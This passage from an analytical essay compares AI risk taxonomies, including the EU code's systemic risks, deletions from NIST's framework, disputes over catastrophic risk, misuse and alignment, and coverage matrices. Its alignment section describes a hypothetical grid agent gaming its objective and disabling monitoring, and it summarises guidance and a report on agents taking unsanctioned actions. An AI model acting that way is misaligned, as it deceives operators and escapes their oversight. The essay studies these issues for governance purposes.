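The drafters also applied this reason unevenly. They kept manipulation on the main list, although their own description of it referred to official guidelines on manipulative practices that the AI Act already prohibits. If a prohibition elsewhere in the Act was a reason to remove discrimination, it was also a reason to remove manipulation. The drafters could reply that they removed only risks that were both covered by other laws and not specific to advanced capabilities, but then the capability condition would have excluded discrimination by itself, and the argument about other laws would be unnecessary.

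CDT wrongly wrote that the drafters had omitted environmental risks altogether. The second list includes "risk to the environment" under risks to society as a whole.

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act also objected, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states. They told the Commission that they had never intended to make assessing these risks voluntary. They thought the drafters had confused the criteria for deciding which models fall under the strict rules with the risks that developers of those models must assess. A model falls under the strict rules because of its capabilities or reach, but its developer must then assess risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, whichever capability they come from.

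The negotiators are good witnesses to what they meant, but when they quoted the definition, they left out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the drafters mainly relied on. They also argued that only legislators may decide the essential content of a law, and that a code of practice can't narrow it. That objection would be serious even if the list were perfectly consistent, because it concerns who may choose what goes on the list.

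The Commission's AI Office had raised a related problem in December. The legal definition also applies to companies that don't sign the code, so the AI Office suggested that some of the criteria and the lists might ultimately belong in its own guidelines.

### What the final text requires

The final text of July 2025 is easy to misread on whether two tiers of risk remain, because it uses the term "systemic risk tiers" for levels of a single risk, such as how much help a model could give an attacker. The answer is in Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which set out two ways in which a company must identify systemic risks.

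The company must always include the four risks on the main list, now called "specified systemic risks". It must also list other risks that its model could pose, based on the five types of effect in the legal definition. For this it must draw on a set of examples, including discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and the environment, as well as new entries such as public mental health and concentration of power. The company then analyses the nature and sources of these other risks and decides which are systemic.

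So two tiers remain, but the lower one is stronger than in March. A company now has to check for discrimination risks even if it doesn't foresee a problem. Samwald and colleagues also added to the sources of risk that a company must take into account, which now include capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights.

However, the company may still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. The final text lists being specific to high-impact capabilities as one of three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, but growing with a model's capabilities as only a "contributing" one. The developer of the model behind the AI tutor could test it, find prejudice against dialect, observe that older models have the same prejudice, and decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer has to report on its process to the AI Office,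 which might disagree.

The final list does much better on the four tests than NIST's three principles. The drafters stated a rule, and it has a strong justification because most of it comes from an act of parliament. It is harder to tell whether the rule produces exactly these four risks, because the drafters never showed how each candidate fared against each criterion. A reader can't find out, for example, why concentration of power is an example while manipulation is on the main list. Moving discrimination was defensible under the legal definition, but the argument about other laws was uneven. In the third draft, the drafters recommended reviewing the code every two years, which would reopen discussion of the list by mid-2027.

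### Deletions from NIST's framework

In the American case, the White House ordered the removal of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from an existing standard, NIST's framework. It gave the order in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, under a heading about protecting free speech and American values. It argued that the government shouldn't interfere with free expression in AI systems, and that the AI the government buys should reflect the truth and not a social agenda.

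This reason is valid for misinformation. A company that tries to reduce misinformation under a government framework has to decide which statements are false, and it may suppress lawful opinions to be safe. Someone can accept this reason and still think misinformation is harmful.

Critics can answer that the harm still exists after the word is deleted. A campaign that deliberately spreads false polling hours is easier to overlook if no text mentions it.

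The free-speech argument applies less clearly to diversity, equity and inclusion. It might support deleting advice about what a system should say on these subjects, but it doesn't obviously support deleting advice about who should be on a company's risk team. It hardly applies to climate change, since the electricity a data centre uses isn't speech. "American values" could cover all three deletions, but the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any other. The plan's stated reason therefore doesn't explain its list of deletions, just as protecting free opinion doesn't explain why the school board removes data leaks.

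Part of the 2025 choice is arbitrary because the reason given for it does not explain two of the three deletions. This does not mean that the White House lacked the authority to make them. NIST is a government agency, and the choice was also political in 2023, when NIST published its text under an administration with views of its own.

The instruction is also hard to carry out consistently, because it concerns "references" rather than risks. For example, the executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) never mentions misinformation, diversity or climate change by name. But NIST wrote there that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", listed the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and defined sustainability. An editor who searched for the forbidden words would leave the summary unchanged, while one who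 looked for the ideas behind them would rewrite several paragraphs. The plan doesn't mention "fair with harmful bias managed", one of the seven characteristics, so neither editor would necessarily change it.

The deletions could matter more for NIST's 2024 companion guide to generative AI, which has separate headings for information integrity and environmental impacts. The plan's instruction covers only the framework, so it is unclear whether NIST will revise the guide to match.

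NIST says on its website that it is revising the framework, but gives no date for the new version. The framework still has its old name on *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST last changed on 30 September 2026. NIST is still building on the framework, and in April 2026 it published a concept note on applying it to critical infrastructure.

### Whether a fair procedure can make up for a weak rule

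Standards bodies often defend a list by saying how many people they consulted. NIST, for instance, calls the process behind its framework consensus-driven, open and transparent. The strength of this defence depends on what the procedure has to decide.

The philosopher John Rawls pointed out that some procedures make their result fair, while others are only meant to produce a fair result. If nobody cheats in a lottery, whoever wins has won fairly, because nothing else determines who ought to win. But a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

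Choosing a list of risks involves questions of both kinds. Nothing determines whether the school board should name four risks or five, so a fair vote can settle the number. A vote can also settle how much privacy matters compared with the cost of checking for leaks. But a vote can't settle whether eye strain is a serious harm under the board's own rule, or whether the board used the same evidence for every candidate, because the board can be wrong about these however many meetings it holds.

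The EU's procedure was open in many respects. In the third draft, the drafters reported 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had taken part since September 2024, welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). But participants had little time to comment. They had from 11 to 30 March to respond to the third draft, and the deadline for the December draft was 15 January, soon after the holidays. Such deadlines are harder for a small charity, which may have one person who also has other work, than for a large company that can put several lawyers on a long text.

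Access was less equal than the number of submissions suggests. The drafters held workshops for the companies that develop the models. For the final round, the European Commission (2025) announced dedicated workshops for those companies and for representatives of the member states, but said only that the chairs planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models. The drafters had some reason to meet developers separately, because developers know which tests they can run. But every risk on the main list adds to developers' costs, so they have an interest in keeping the list short.

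It is hard to tell whether this access affected the list. The drafters kept discrimination on the main list after the comments on the first draft but removed it after the comments on the second. They credited feedback for several other changes, such as going back to the name "loss of control", but gave only legal reasons for this one. They didn't report which groups had asked for it. The timing is equally consistent with pressure from developers and with a closer reading of Article 3(65).

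Taking part didn't guarantee influence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) sat in the plenary and three of the four working groups, but still complained that the third draft moved further away from protecting fundamental rights. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used its *EU AI Act* to repeat concerns about the main list that it had raised since the first draft. The company wanted developers to focus on more immediate risks instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

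A narrow list also restricted later participation. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter (CDT, 2025) that independent assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified. Companies could also argue that they didn't need to share information about optional risks with the businesses that build on their models. Outsiders who lost the argument over the list would therefore have fewer chances to find evidence for reopening that argument.

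More participation can still help a great deal. Participants can propose risks that the drafters overlooked, and point out when a reason for dropping one risk also applies to another. NIST is testing a way to broaden early input into AI standards by publishing preliminary texts that it calls "zero drafts". It published one on documenting AI systems in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. Early input can improve the reasons behind a standard, provided that the writers then publish those reasons.

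### What a standard should publish

Most of these disputes would have been narrower if the writers had published the scope of their list, the rule for including a risk, the candidates they rejected and the reason for each rejection. For the school board, this would take about a page. Its scope could be harm to pupils from AI tutors, leaving harm to teachers' jobs for another document. Its rule could be that a risk goes on the list if it can seriously harm a pupil and if a school can test for it in a day. Part of the record might then look like this:

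| Candidate | Serious harm? | Testable in a day? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Listed |
| Leaked pupil data | Yes | Yes | Listed |
| Bullying by the tutor | Yes | Yes | Listed |
| Eye strain | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Loss of independent thinking | Yes | No | Rejected until a test exists |

A parent who disagrees can now dispute a single entry. A researcher who invents a one-day test of independent thinking knows that the board should add the risk. The table also shows that, under the rule, the board is leaving out a serious harm only because it is hard to test for. The board might deal with that harm another way, such as through teacher training, or change the rule.

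None of the three cases has a record like this. The EU's drafters came closest, with their criteria and notes on changes. Their third draft required companies to document how they had selected further risks, though the drafters did not do this for their own list. NIST published its drafts, but readers had to compare them to find out what it had dropped. Schuett and Anderljung did so and noticed that the March 2022 draft was missing a passage on catastrophic risk from NIST's concept paper.

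Publishing rejected candidates has drawbacks. A company might treat "rejected" as "safe" and tell a court that the standard's writers had dismissed the risk. The EU's drafters anticipated a similar problem and stated in the third draft that a gap in the code doesn't release companies from their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A standard could put the same statement above its list of rejected candidates. The list would also show lobbyists which entry to attack, but well-connected lobbyists probably know that already, and a public record would give everyone else the same information.

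A government could still delete a risk, but it would have to change the rule or explain why the risk no longer meets it. Anyone could then check whether a new rule also removes risks that the government wants to keep. The writers should also set a date for reviewing the rejected candidates. Schuett and Anderljung suggested that NIST commit to updates "every two years and as appropriate", which would give the researcher with a new test a set time to present it.

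## Three disputed omissions: catastrophic risk, misuse and alignment

Schuett and Anderljung found three gaps in NIST's March 2022 draft besides its short list of principles: catastrophic risk, misuse and alignment. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues made overlapping criticisms the same week in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), on behalf of a group of researchers at UC Berkeley.

Suppose a company sells forty regional utilities an AI agent that balances their electricity grids. The agent decides when to charge electric cars and heat homes, and in an emergency it can cut off a district. The agent could fail at all forty utilities in the same cold week, which is a catastrophic risk. An operator could use it to black out a town on purpose, which is misuse. Or the agent could pursue a goal nobody meant to give it, which is a failure of alignment.

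### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm to society, usually with a low probability. NIST had mentioned such risks three months before the draft, in its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). The paper gave effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of what makes AI risks hard to manage. NIST wanted organisations to consider the "aggregate risks" from such effects and the need to align increasingly powerful systems.

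NIST took much of this wording from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that draws attention to catastrophic risks. Jared Brown had used the same four descriptions in the institute's 2021 submission to NIST, where he wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". NIST left out "existential" and added "costly outcomes". Aguirre, Brown and colleagues (2022) welcomed NIST's version in *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper*.

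The passage was missing from the March draft, although NIST wrote on the first page that the draft built on the concept paper. The draft kept only a sentence about risks that are unlikely for now but have "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". Barrett and colleagues found this unclear and suggested the wording "could cause very high adverse impacts if they occur". They also asked NIST to restore the passage, as did Schuett and Anderljung and the Future of Life Institute (2022). The passage was largely in the institute's own words, so the three requests are less independent than they look.

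The commenters' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems might cause a catastrophe for society, even if the chance is small.
2. An unlikely harm deserves attention if it is large enough.
3. Organisations tend to neglect such harms unless a standard mentions them.
4. Therefore, NIST's framework should mention them.

To support the first premise, Schuett and Anderljung cited AI researchers, public figures such as Stephen Hawking, and the British government's AI strategy. These citations show that well-informed people were worried, but not how a catastrophe would happen. Barrett and colleagues described a mechanism in which one flaw in a general-purpose model can cause simultaneous failures in the many sectors that build on it. The forty utilities face a smaller version of this problem, because a kind of weather missing from the agent's training data could make it fail at all of them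 on the same night.

The third premise is plausible because no single organisation normally deals with a disaster that spans forty utilities. In its 2021 submission, UC Berkeley asked NIST to cover risks that AI designers might consider outside their organisation's usual scope.

Opponents can reply that such risks are speculative. A utility can count last year's outages, but it has no record of forty grids failing together, so any probability it assigns is a guess. NIST took a similar position in its July 2024 generative AI profile, which supplements the framework with proposed actions for managing the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile concentrates on risks that already had empirical evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

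That rule would keep a rare disaster off the list until it had happened once. A record with no disasters is good evidence against frequent ones but provides little evidence about rare ones, as with the delivery robots. Engineers can also find evidence about a disaster's causes before it happens. For example, they can establish that all forty utilities use the same agent and test that agent on simulated cold weeks.

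A better objection is that "catastrophic" describes a harm's severity, not its type. A blackout can last ten minutes or ten days, and the utility should record both under "blackout" with different severity ratings. A separate heading for catastrophes would overlap with all the others. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, Chaudhari described misuse as one route to catastrophe, so the same scenario can belong under both the misuse and catastrophe headings.

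This is a good reason not to add a category, but the commenters mainly wanted a passage in the section on challenges for risk management. Such a passage could also point out that rating risks one at a time can miss their combined probability. Suppose the grid company identifies 200 independent ways for its agent to black out a region, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, and ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000. It would ignore all 200, although the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2% per year, and about 18% over ten years. The concept paper's phrase "aggregate risks" would have directed the company to this combined risk.

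NIST also had a precedent for rating catastrophes in SP 800-30, its 2012 guide to assessing information security risks, which has a scale with a level for "severe or catastrophic" effects. Both groups of commenters cited the guide, and Barrett and colleagues pointed out that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers to it indirectly, through another guide. But the precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the threshold for that level is low. An event reaches it if, for example, it causes major financial loss or stops an organisation from performing one of its main functions, and a single death can be enough. A company could therefore use the scale for years without considering any harm greater than its own bankruptcy, even though the scale does include effects on the nation.

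Some critics worry that talk of catastrophes draws attention away from harms that are already happening. A small utility may have only one risk officer, who can't study both a continental blackout and why the agent keeps cutting off the same poor district. However, the two concerns overlap more than the objection suggests. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) lists factors that could make an AI system's effects catastrophic, including the same bias affecting a large part of the population. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told NIST in 2021 that current AI could have lasting effects too, such as long-term environmental change.

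The UC Berkeley researchers also suggested limiting the work by dividing AI systems into a few very large general-purpose models, narrower applications built on them, and small stand-alone systems. They expected mainly the first group to have substantial potential to affect the whole of society. A standard could therefore require the most from the developers of those models and exempt a shop's stock predictor. This division needs an exception for systems like the grid agent, because a narrow application can be dangerous if it controls something vital and everyone uses the same one.

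NIST partly accepted the proposal. By August 2022 it had added that development and deployment should stop if "catastrophic risks are present", and it kept this in the final framework of January 2023. This is stronger in one way than the dropped passage in the concept paper, which only asked organisations to consider such risks. But NIST didn't define "catastrophic" or explain how to find out whether such a risk is present. It also changed the condition for resuming work. The August draft required the risks to be sufficiently "mitigated", while the January version required them to be sufficiently "managed". Elsewhere, the framework includes accepting a risk among the ways of responding to it, so a company could argue, probably against NIST's intention, that it had managed a catastrophic risk by accepting it.

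NIST also restored the concept paper's four descriptions of risk but paired each with its opposite, writing that risks can be long-term or short-term, high or low in probability, systemic or localised, and high or low in impact. This is true of every risk, so it doesn't direct attention to rare, catastrophic ones.

NIST also made a more practical change after UC Berkeley objected that the August draft limited measurement and responses to the "most significant" risks. In the final version, NIST asked organisations to measure the most significant risks first but no longer limited measurement to them. It still asked for planned responses only to high-priority risks. The grid company might therefore measure some of its 200 unlikely blackout scenarios, but it wouldn't need a plan for any of them.

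### Misuse

Schuett and Anderljung separated misuse, abuse and accidents by asking whether the user intended harm and had permission to use the system. In the grid example, the cases look like this:

| Case | Did the user intend harm? | Was the user authorised? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator selects the wrong town | No | Yes | Accident |
| An operator blacks out a town to settle a grudge | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
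| A hacker does the same with a stolen password | Yes | No | Abuse |

Many other writers use "misuse" for both of the intentional cases, and so do the next paragraphs unless the difference matters.

In the March 2022 draft, NIST mentioned only "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data", in its entry on resilience and security. Schuett and Anderljung proposed a new socio-technical characteristic called "Misuse/Abuse". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

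1. Some people will use AI systems to cause serious harm on purpose.
2. Organisations can anticipate some of these uses and make them harder.
3. The draft covered only some of them, and not explicitly enough to make organisations look for the rest.
4. Therefore, misuse needs its own entry.

As examples, they mentioned language models that write fake news and, citing a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, drug-discovery systems that someone could use to identify new toxins. The drug-discovery case is a useful test for a taxonomy because the system can be misused even when its predictions are accurate and nobody has broken into it. A company that checks only whether the model works as intended would find no problem.

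"Misuse" was an awkward name for the proposed entry because NIST's entries were properties of a trustworthy system, such as accuracy and safety. "Resistance to misuse" would have fitted the list.

The second premise has limits too. A company that sells kitchen knives can't prevent stabbings, and it would be odd to call its knives untrustworthy for that reason. But AI suppliers often have more control, because they can check who their customers are, refuse some requests and look for suspicious patterns of use. Schuett and Anderljung asked only for measures that are possible, which allows for systems whose makers can do very little after the sale.

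NIST's best reply would have been that security already covers misuse. In the final framework, a secure system prevents "unauthorized access and use". That clearly covers the hacker with the stolen password. The operator with a grudge is allowed to log in, so whether security covers that case depends on what counts as unauthorised use. If the utility forbids cutting off a town without an emergency, an operator who does so is arguably making unauthorised use of the system. But somebody has to think of a misuse before forbidding it, and the commenters wanted the framework to prompt people to do that.

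Resilience fits less well. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or returns to normal afterwards. The agent is working normally while the operator blacks out the town, so it has nothing to recover from.

UC Berkeley's September 2022 response to NIST's second draft contained the clearest test for separating security from misuse. For each case, an organisation should ask whether someone could attack the AI system, or could use it to attack something or someone else. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers attacks on AI systems. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent these attacks, since they may lose data or customers. When someone uses a company's product against strangers, most of the harm falls on the strangers. If a standard covers only security, companies will probably do more about the risk they already had a reason to manage.

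The UC Berkeley researchers suggested a procedure instead of a new characteristic. An organisation would work with security staff to list possible misuses at every major stage of a system's life, and include them in its usual risk assessments. It would review the list at least once a year and give people inside and outside the organisation a way to report concerns. For the grid company, listing misuses might take an afternoon with a utility's operators, who know better than the programmers how someone could abuse the controls. The procedure seems more useful than a heading, although a heading would make it harder to skip.

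The researchers also asked NIST, first in April and again in September, to insert "(or abuse/misuse)" after the word "use" in its sentence about adversarial use. NIST added "(or abuse or misuse)" there in the 2023 framework, but it didn't add a characteristic or make listing misuses an explicit part of identifying risks. At that step, it asked organisations to document "potentially beneficial uses", which UC Berkeley had also wanted, but it didn't ask them to document harmful ones. The framework also has a more general line about anticipating the risks of use "beyond intended use". A hurried company might think only of customers who use the agent on the wrong kind of grid, and overlook the sabotage that a careful company would include.

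NIST has since dealt with misuse much more fully in guidance separate from the framework. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a first draft on 26 July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. A foundation model is a large model on which others build many applications, and "dual-use" means that people can use it for good or harm. The second draft added material for other companies in the supply chain, but model developers remained the main audience. The grid company would have to notice that guidance written mostly for its supplier also concerned its own operators.

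The first of the twelve risks in the generative AI profile is that a system could make it easier to obtain information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This risk is close to the drug-discovery example. *NIST Seeks Comments on Draft AI Guidance Documents*, a forum post, had complained that the draft profile took these dangers too lightly and asked only for careful monitoring. It also objected that the draft relied on a RAND study whose results applied only to a model accessed through its developer's interface, where the developer keeps some control.

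To assess how much a model would actually help someone who wants to do harm, researchers can measure "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with an AI system compared with what they could do without it, in a randomised trial. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. Half may use the AI system and half only a search engine. If 30 of the first 50 succeed and 20 of the other 50, the uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological problems of these studies.

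In November 2026, NIST released a draft on the subject, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027. NIST's centre for advanced AI has also worked with the company Scale on DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

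Such measurements partly answer the complaint that misuse is too vague to manage, because two laboratories can compare their results. However, measuring uplift isn't enough to measure risk. A trial can show that a model makes a harmful task easier, but not how many people want to attempt it or whether they resemble the volunteers. It would also miss the operator with a grudge, who needs access to the controls but no extra skill.

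### Alignment

Alignment is the property of an AI system that reliably acts as its operators intend or as human values require. The lost passage in the concept paper had mentioned it alongside catastrophic risk, so one deletion removed both. Schuett and Anderljung wanted a new guiding principle, "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", for roughly these reasons:

1. AI systems often find ways of pursuing a goal that their designers didn't intend.
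2. Such behaviour matters more as systems become more capable and general.
3. Nothing in the draft required organisations to look for it.
4. Therefore, alignment should be a principle for developing and using AI.

Suppose a utility tells the grid agent to minimize complaints about power cuts. The agent learns that it gets fewer complaints when it cuts off districts where the phone masts also lose power, because people there can't call. It has followed the instruction without doing what the utility intended, which was to keep people supplied with electricity.

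Now suppose the utility changes the goal to keeping the total cost of power cuts low. The agent always cuts off the same poor district, because lost working hours cost least there. The managers may have intended this, in which case the agent is aligned with their intentions. Many people would still think that it violates a human value, fairness. Schuett and Anderljung distinguished the normative problem of deciding what values an AI system should follow from the technical problem of getting it to follow them. A standard can help with the technical problem, but the normative problem is political in this case, and a rule such as "share power cuts equally" would need somebody with the authority to adopt it.

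Alignment with an operator's intentions is the easier target, as Schuett and Anderljung expected, but an agent that follows those intentions perfectly is also the best tool for an operator who wants to cause harm. A standard that required this alignment but ignored misuse could make such an operator more dangerous, so the proposals to cover alignment and misuse are better adopted together.

The most serious objection is that nobody can audit alignment. NIST wanted its framework to focus on criteria that organisations can measure and test. An auditor can't look up the utility's intentions, which may be vague or differ between managers. The agent might also behave well in every test and badly in a situation that nobody tried, so no finite number of tests can establish that it will always act as intended.

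This would be a strong argument against listing alignment as a measurable characteristic. It is weaker against listing alignment as a guiding principle, because in 2021 NIST defined guiding principles as values that nobody can measure consistently across settings. Fairness could be on the list without a test, so alignment could be too. Auditors can also look for failures without proving that there are none, as they do with financial fraud. The utility could write down which districts the agent may cut off and for what reasons, and the auditor could compare a year of decisions with that document. This would probably expose the trick with the phone masts, but not a problem that first appears in next year's storm.

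Alignment belongs in more than one place, because the word covers several things. The demand that an agent respect human values is a principle. How reliably it follows instructions is a property, which tests can partly measure. A badly chosen goal is a risk source, because it can cause harm even when everything else works.

The last approach gives a company the most to do. In September 2022, UC Berkeley researchers proposed adding a question to NIST's *Playbook*, a set of suggestions for applying the framework, about what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors could be incentivized" by a system's objectives. Their example was social media algorithms that learned to show people extremist content because it kept them engaged. An engineer could ask the same question about "fewest complaints" when the utility chose that goal, and might think of the phone masts before anyone lost power. Answering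 the question doesn't require a theory of human values, but it does depend on the engineer's imagination.

NIST's final framework has no heading for alignment. In its summary, NIST wrote that responsible practices can help people "align" their choices about how to design, develop and use AI with their aims and values. This refers to people's decisions rather than the system's behaviour. NIST also asks organisations to be able to switch off systems whose performance or results are "inconsistent with intended use", which would help the utility once it had discovered the trick. Alignment is also not among the twelve risks in the generative AI profile.

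The US government came closer in October 2026 with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and banned the action. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies don't treat an agent obeying a hacker's planted instruction as the primary cause of a control incident.

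They also distinguish control incidents, where an AI system is the source of the incident, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions causes both, while one that makes unauthorised payments may cause only a control incident.

By then, agents had already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that this happened in 10 of 122 test runs in 2026.

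The definition covers only some alignment failures. The grid agent would clearly cause a control incident if it disabled the utility's monitoring so that it could keep cutting off districts. The phone masts are a borderline case because the utility never told the agent to silence customers, but it may be hard to name a control that the agent compromised. The poor district falls outside the definition because the agent did what its managers wanted and stayed within its limits. The agencies covered a part of alignment that investigators can check from records and left the question of values to others.

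Their ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. The practices include giving agents only the access they need, telling them the limits of the task, and preparing ways to stop them quickly. The utility could adopt all of these without deciding what alignment means.

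### What remains in the core framework

Of the three gaps, misuse has received the most attention since 2022, but mostly in separate documents:

| Gap | Core framework, 2023 | Later US documents |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | An instruction to stop when such risks are present, without a definition | Weapons-related risks in the generative AI profile, which leaves out speculative ones |
| Misuse | A few words under resilience, and a line on use beyond what was intended | Misuse guidance of 2024 and 2025, the generative AI profile, the 2026 draft on uplift |
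| Alignment | No entry, only a way to switch off systems that depart from intended use | The 2026 practices on uninstructed actions |

This arrangement is defensible because NIST wrote the core framework for every kind of AI system, and a company with a spam filter doesn't need a procedure for weapons or runaway agents. Separate documents can also go into detail and change faster. The EU made a similar choice when it put its four specified risks in a code for the most advanced models.

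But a company has to know which of the other documents it needs. The grid company uses a narrow agent that controls something vital, and the core framework wouldn't refer it to guidance on misuse or control incidents. Most of that guidance didn't exist in 2023. A few questions in the core could solve this. For example, NIST could ask whether the same failure could occur at many organisations at once, whether someone could use the system against others, and whether its goal could reward behaviour that nobody wants. A company that answered yes could turn to the longer guidance, while the maker of the spam filter would finish in a few minutes.

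NIST is revising the framework, so it could add such questions soon. But the White House's July 2025 instruction concerned only what to remove, and NIST's own timetable requires a formal review with outside input only by 2028.

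## Finding gaps by comparing taxonomies

Schuett and Anderljung found one of the three gaps in NIST's draft by comparing it with the earlier concept paper. Writers of a standard can search for gaps more systematically by comparing their draft with other lists of AI risks, usually in one of two kinds of table. A crosswalk matches the categories of one framework to those of another, as NIST did in 2021 when it compared its three classes with three policy documents. A coverage matrix has a row for each risk in a reference set and a column for each framework, and each cell shows whether the framework names the risk. Some software now includes ready-made crosswalks. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes an open-source tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, that links risk lists from NIST, IBM, MIT and others.

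### Building a coverage matrix

Suppose a country's banks want a standard for customer-service chatbots, and the people writing it wonder which risks they are forgetting. They start by choosing a reference set. *The AI risk repository*, a database from MIT and elsewhere, sorts risks into 24 "subdomains", and the writers pick eight of them as the rows of a table.

Next they code some existing frameworks, which means reading every risk in a framework and deciding which row it belongs to. The researchers behind *The AI risk repository* have already done this for NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, a 2024 framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260, and IBM's 2025 list of AI risks. These are their results for the eight rows:

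| Risk | NIST | TC260 | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | Yes | – |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Yes | – | Yes |
| Power centralization | – | – | – |
| Environmental harm | Yes | – | Yes |
| AI pursuing its own goals | – | Yes | – |
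| Multi-agent risks | – | – | – |

Twelve of the 24 cells are empty, and each framework covers four of the eight risks (50%). But the frameworks tie because of which risks were chosen as rows. Across all 24 subdomains, NIST covers 10 (42%), TC260 covers 15 (63%) and IBM covers 16 (67%).

The last step is to decide which empty cells matter for the banks' standard. None of the three frameworks covers power centralization, in which AI concentrates wealth and influence in a few hands. The writers might reasonably leave it out too, recording as their reason that a rule for one bank's chatbot can't do much about it. The frameworks also omit multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, but the standard needs an entry for these. Customers may soon send their own AI assistants to argue with the bank's chatbot about an overdraft fee, and the two systems could agree on something that neither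 the bank nor the customer wanted.

An empty cell can also result from how the risks were coded. NIST's profile has a heading for information security, which covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. The repository's coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so this heading probably went under cyberattacks and left the row on vulnerabilities empty. Reading NIST's text would show that it has no gap there.

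A simple yes or no also hides how closely two categories match. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) distinguish exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and have matched its taxonomy to 18 other frameworks. For example, their category for worse outcomes for protected groups has only a broad match in NIST's "harmful bias and homogenization", because NIST's category also includes other things.

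They also point out that a crosswalk can't reveal a category missing from its starting list, because that category has no row. So they also took the twelve risks in NIST's profile and looked for each one in their own taxonomy. Seven had direct matches, four had partial matches, and intellectual property as such had none. Coverage is 58% if only direct matches count and 92% if partial matches count too. They prefer "named gaps over weak matches", since a client who knows that copyright is missing can use another framework for it.

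### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The repository's researchers searched an academic database and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for texts that combined terms for AI, for frameworks or reviews, and for risk. Citations and early suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed the most promising records first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were no longer finding relevant ones.

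Stopping early saved the reviewers from reading another 9,343 abstracts, but they may have missed important papers. The software had ranked one paper they already knew to be important several thousand places down the list, while a different model placed it among the first two records. They could correct that mistake only because they already knew the paper.

The researchers read 91 texts in full and included 43. They later added 31 of another 122 that experts recommended, for a total of 74. Only 21 of the 74 came from the database search, so a framework's chances of inclusion depend a good deal on whether someone cites or recommends it. The researchers excluded texts that weren't in English and texts about a single sector, such as medicine.

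They copied each risk in its original wording. To sort the risks by type of harm, they began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues, and changed it whenever a risk didn't fit. Most of the misfits concerned attacks on AI systems, failures of the systems themselves, and competition or poor governance among developers. The result has seven domains, which contain the 24 subdomains:

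- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

One person coded each risk and discussed difficult cases with the team. The team could place 87% of the entries, and the rest were too vague or didn't meet their definition of a risk. They haven't yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way, so a difference of one or two subdomains between frameworks means little.

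The 2024 edition of *The AI risk repository* listed 777 risks from 43 frameworks, and the March 2026 edition lists 1,725 from 74. The added frameworks account for about 31 entries each, compared with 18 for the original 43. However, the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24, with the addition of multi-agent risks. Most of the 948 new entries therefore repeat or refine kinds of risk that were already there, unless some new kinds of risk went unnoticed under the broad headings.

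A typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest cover one and the broadest covers 20. These are the subdomains that appear in the most and the fewest frameworks:

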